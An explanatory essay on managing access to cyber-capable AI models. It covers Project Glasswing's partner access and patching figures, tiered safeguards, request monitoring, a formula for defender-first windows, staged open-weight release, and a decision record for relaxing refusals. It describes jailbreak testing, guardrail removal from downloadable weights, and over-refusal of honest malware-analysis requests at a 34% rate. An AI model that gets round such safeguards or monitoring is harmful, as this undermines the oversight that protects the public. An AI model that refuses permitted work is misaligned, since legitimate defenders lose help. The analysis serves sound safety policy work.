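Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders, began in April by giving about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. In June the company added about 150 more in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need such tools. Even if only 200,000 need them, Glasswing would have reached about one in a thousand.

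The partners can still protect many other people, because most of them run critical infrastructure or maintain widely used software. Anthropic estimates that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. But a small hospital gets no help with its own network, and it benefits only if a partner maintains software the hospital uses and the hospital installs the repair.

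Outsiders also need to hear what the partners find. Quartz (2026) reports that in May Anthropic changed its policy on sharing findings, under pressure from lawmakers and others who said that restricting the findings could disadvantage smaller organisations.

In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with a separate verification programme to form three tiers of access, as Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. Tiers let a company unlock only what a user needs. Anthropic's plans for biologists, for example, lifted the biology safeguards but kept the cyber ones. Someone who stole a virologist's account could misuse it for biology but not for hacking.

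A defender in the middle of an attack does not have time to wait for approval. Commey suggests an emergency mode for responders whose identity the provider already knows. It would cover one incident, run in an isolated workspace, keep logs that nobody could secretly alter, and be followed by a review. Something like this could have helped Hugging Face in July. Attackers would try to use it too, so the provider would have to test whether someone with stolen credentials could get in.

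### General access with monitoring

Anthropic believes its filters made Fable 5 fit for general release. At launch, the filters diverted requests in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and found none. However, Anthropic acknowledged that AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test.

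Anthropic also began keeping all requests and answers for 30 days, even for business customers, because some attacks are visible only across many requests. It said it would use these records only for safety. This is a drawback for law firms and hospitals with confidential records, and some will choose an open-weight model instead. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the company added privacy protections for businesses in September, when it released Fable 5.1. Anthropic still limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners.

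Saxe proposes monitoring without refusals, but we can't tell from Fable 5 whether that would work, because Anthropic used both. A company could find out by choosing a low-risk kind of request, dropping refusals of it for a random half of its accounts for a month, and comparing misuse in the two halves. If misuse hardly differed, the refusals were probably preventing little misuse.

### How long a defender-first window has to be

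A defender-first window gives defenders a head start only if they have protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the window closes. Commey gives the chance of this as:

μ/(μ+λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ))

μ (mu) is the yearly rate at which the chosen defenders put protection in place, λ is again the rate at which sophisticated adversaries find a substitute, and τ (tau) is the length of the window in years. The fraction is the chance that defenders would finish first if the window never closed. The bracket is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

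Suppose defenders take 4.8 months on average, adversaries take 5.5 months, and the window lasts six months. Then μ is 12 ÷ 4.8, or 2.5, λ is 12 ÷ 5.5, or about 2.18, and τ is 0.5. The fraction is about 0.53 and the bracket about 0.90, so the probability that protection comes first is only about 0.48, even though defenders are faster on average and the window is longer than they usually need.

The next table keeps the adversaries at 5.5 months and changes the other two numbers.

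| Length of window | Defenders take 9.6 months | Defenders take 4.8 months | Defenders take 2.4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| 6 months | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| 12 months | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| No end | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.70 |

Doubling the window from six months to twelve raises the chance that it works from 0.48 to 0.53, while halving the time defenders need raises it to 0.68. Fast defenders with a three-month window do better than slower ones with unlimited time, because a longer window does not stop adversaries from finding a substitute. In an extreme case, where defenders take two years and adversaries three months, a one-year window works only 11% of the time.

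The inputs are rough. The 4.8 months is an illustrative value from Commey, and the 5.5 months is the midpoint of AISI's estimated lag for open-weight models. Adversaries could steal a model sooner than that, or need months to get downloaded weights running. The formula assumes that none of the chosen defenders leaks the model and that every repair works. It assigns no value to a repair that arrives a week late, though such a repair still prevents later attacks.

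Commey recommends tying the end of the window to milestones, such as tested patches and coverage of important open-source software, because a date alone does not show that anyone is safer. A company that follows this advice should also set a date by which the window must end, or slow repairs could make a temporary restriction permanent.

### When both sides get the same model

*The Oracle's Gambit* compares early access with immediate release by simulating a week-by-week contest between an attacker and a defender. The attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit. The defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and release a patch, which users take another nine weeks to install. A better AI model raises each side's chance of completing a step in any week.

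If both sides always have the same model, moving them from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raises the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34. The defender's welfare barely changes, from −13.79 to −13.22. A welfare of −1 is roughly the damage from one week of attacks on an unpatched flaw. Giving the defender Mythos Preview early improves the defender's welfare to −9.47 and cuts the frequency of attacks to 0.26.

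The paper's estimates of each side's weekly chances help to explain this. Adding up the average waits for each step, and leaving out exploits that the attacker works out from a patch, gives:

| Models | Attacker has an exploit after | Defender releases a patch after |
|---|---|---|
| Both have GPT-4o | 39 weeks | 35 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Attacker has Claude Opus 4.6, defender has Mythos Preview | 12 weeks | 10 weeks |

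Better models speed up both attackers and defenders, but speed up attackers more, mainly because their estimated chance of writing an exploit in a given week rises from 4% to 26%. Giving defenders early access puts them narrowly ahead again.

Those estimates came from a language model, not from observing real attackers. The researchers had GPT-5.1 play five security experts and estimate the chances from test scores and developers' documents. When they varied the estimates at random, early access was still the best choice in 80% to 95% of cases. But they based the size of the variations on how much the five simulated experts disagreed, and five versions of one model could easily share the same mistake.

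For Mythos Preview, the recommended window in the simulation is about 168 days when there are two flaws to fix, and half that when there is one. The simulation also assumes that the attacker cannot find a substitute during the window. If substitutes take 5.5 months to find on average, as in the example above, the attacker would find one within 168 days about 63% of the time. The simulation therefore supports giving defenders early access more strongly than it supports any particular length of window.

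### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Anthropic said in May that it had kept Mythos Preview from the public because no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. While its partners searched their own software for flaws, Anthropic scanned open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by late May the company had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75.

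Patches took two weeks on average, but that average can only count flaws that maintainers had fixed, so the true figure must be higher. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost nothing was fixed and that the company was asking people to trust it without details (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*).

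A dashboard from Anthropic (2026) shows how far the open-source work had got by 2 November.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, some without an outside check | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, with just 15 new ones in two months when the company added almost 12,000 findings. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked this criticism against the dashboard and found it only partly justified. Neither count includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products. Many reports were also recent, leaving maintainers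 little time to respond.

Even so, the programme found flaws much faster than people could repair them. VulnCheck also noticed that duplicates in the ledger rose from two to 1,670 between September and November. It had warned that other people would find the same flaws if reports waited too long. Attackers could find them too, so finding a flaw early helps less if it then sits in a queue.

Repairs went faster when the model's users owned the software. In three weeks, companies used Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own code. That is over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by November. The comparison is loose because the companies' flaws may have been easier to fix, but it suggests that defenders were held back more by a shortage of people to check and install repairs than by a lack of access to the best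 model.

Anthropic has tried to ease this bottleneck by offering free scans to open-source projects that ask for them, as described in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). VulnCheck objects that this leaves maintainers to do the checking, citing the widely used program curl, which had rejected 19 of the 34 reports it published and confirmed six, all of low severity. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also describes a $35 million fund for organisations that help maintainers, but the fund pays in credits for using Claude, which do not give tired volunteers more time.

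Maintainers also can't safely leave the repairs to AI yet. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious and complex flaws, using the looser guardrails for approved defenders. The models seldom produced a complete repair that left the rest of the program unchanged. They often blocked some ways of exploiting a flaw but missed others, and a maintainer who installs such a partial repair may wrongly believe the problem is solved. The models may do better on simpler flaws.

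Defenders also had less time than Anthropic expected. In early June it predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within six to twelve months. GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits, arrived in August. By then defenders had had a head start of only four or five months, and most of the repairs to open-source software had not been made.

### Open weights last

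Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) proposes two tests for a company considering publishing a model. The first assesses the model by what harmful tasks it can complete, how easily people can use it, and what happens if someone removes the guardrails. The second assesses its surroundings by whether organisations can repair their systems early, catch attacks in progress and use AI to strengthen their defences. A model that fails today could pass later without changing if the defences improve.

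The American company recommends widening access in steps, for example through a monitored API, and taking each step only when the evidence supports it. Before publishing the weights of its model Inkling, it ran internal tests, gave four outside organisations early access and retrained the model to bring out its most dangerous abilities. It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. It also considered whether harmful abilities would be easier to use because Inkling can handle images and sound or is easy to customise.

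Inkling was not among the most capable models, so its release did little to answer the question about surroundings. For a stronger model, a company would need something to measure. One possible measure is the share of reported flaws that maintainers have patched, which was about 12% in November, according to Anthropic's figures. By that measure, open-source software was not ready for a downloadable model much better than those already available.

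Tse and colleagues sort open-weight models into three zones. A company can publish a green model if the risk stays acceptable even after someone removes its guardrails. It should release a yellow model in stages or only to approved users, and hold back a red one. They also want developers to repeat the relevant tests after any material change to a model's training, the tools it can use or how people access it.

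Guardrails on downloadable weights can still deter casual misusers, and Commey's rule for removable guardrails allows for this. But Tse and colleagues point out that if a skilled team removes the guardrails and publishes the altered copy, a casual misuser only has to download it. A company should therefore check how quickly such copies of its earlier models appeared and how many people downloaded them. If the copies spread within days, it should assume that the guardrails on its next model will deter very few people.

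Hosting a model before publishing its weights gives a company some time to learn about it while the company still controls access. Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 for eleven days first. That is long enough for outside testers to find an obvious danger, but probably too short for defenders to do much about it.

### A decision record

A company should write down its reasons before it relaxes a guardrail, so it can't quietly change the test afterwards. Commey suggests recording which groups the change affects, the evidence for each estimate and the events that would reopen the decision, such as a new foreign model or a large fall in the cost of running one.

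The example below is for a hosted model that refuses too many requests to analyse malicious software. The figures are invented, except for the 34% refusal rate, which Campbell and colleagues found for models from 2024.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | Explain what a malicious program does. Requests to improve, repair or disguise one stay blocked |
| Substitute | GLM-5.3 on a private server completed 46 of 50 test tasks, against 48 for the company's model |
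| Groups affected | Small security teams gain most. Sophisticated adversaries gain little. Opportunistic misusers may learn how to adapt a program they already have |
| Expected benefit | Refusals of honest requests fall from 34% to below 5% |
| Measures to watch | Honest requests refused; harmful answers in a monthly sample of 3,000 conversations |
| Finding that restores the guardrail | One confirmed answer in the sample that made a malicious program work better. The filter returns the same day for unverified users while staff investigate |

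A sample that is too small can miss rare harmful answers. If one conversation in 1,000 produced a harmful answer, a sample of 1,000 would contain none about 37% of the time, and the company could wrongly conclude that the change was safe. With 3,000 conversations, the chance of missing the problem would fall to about 5%.
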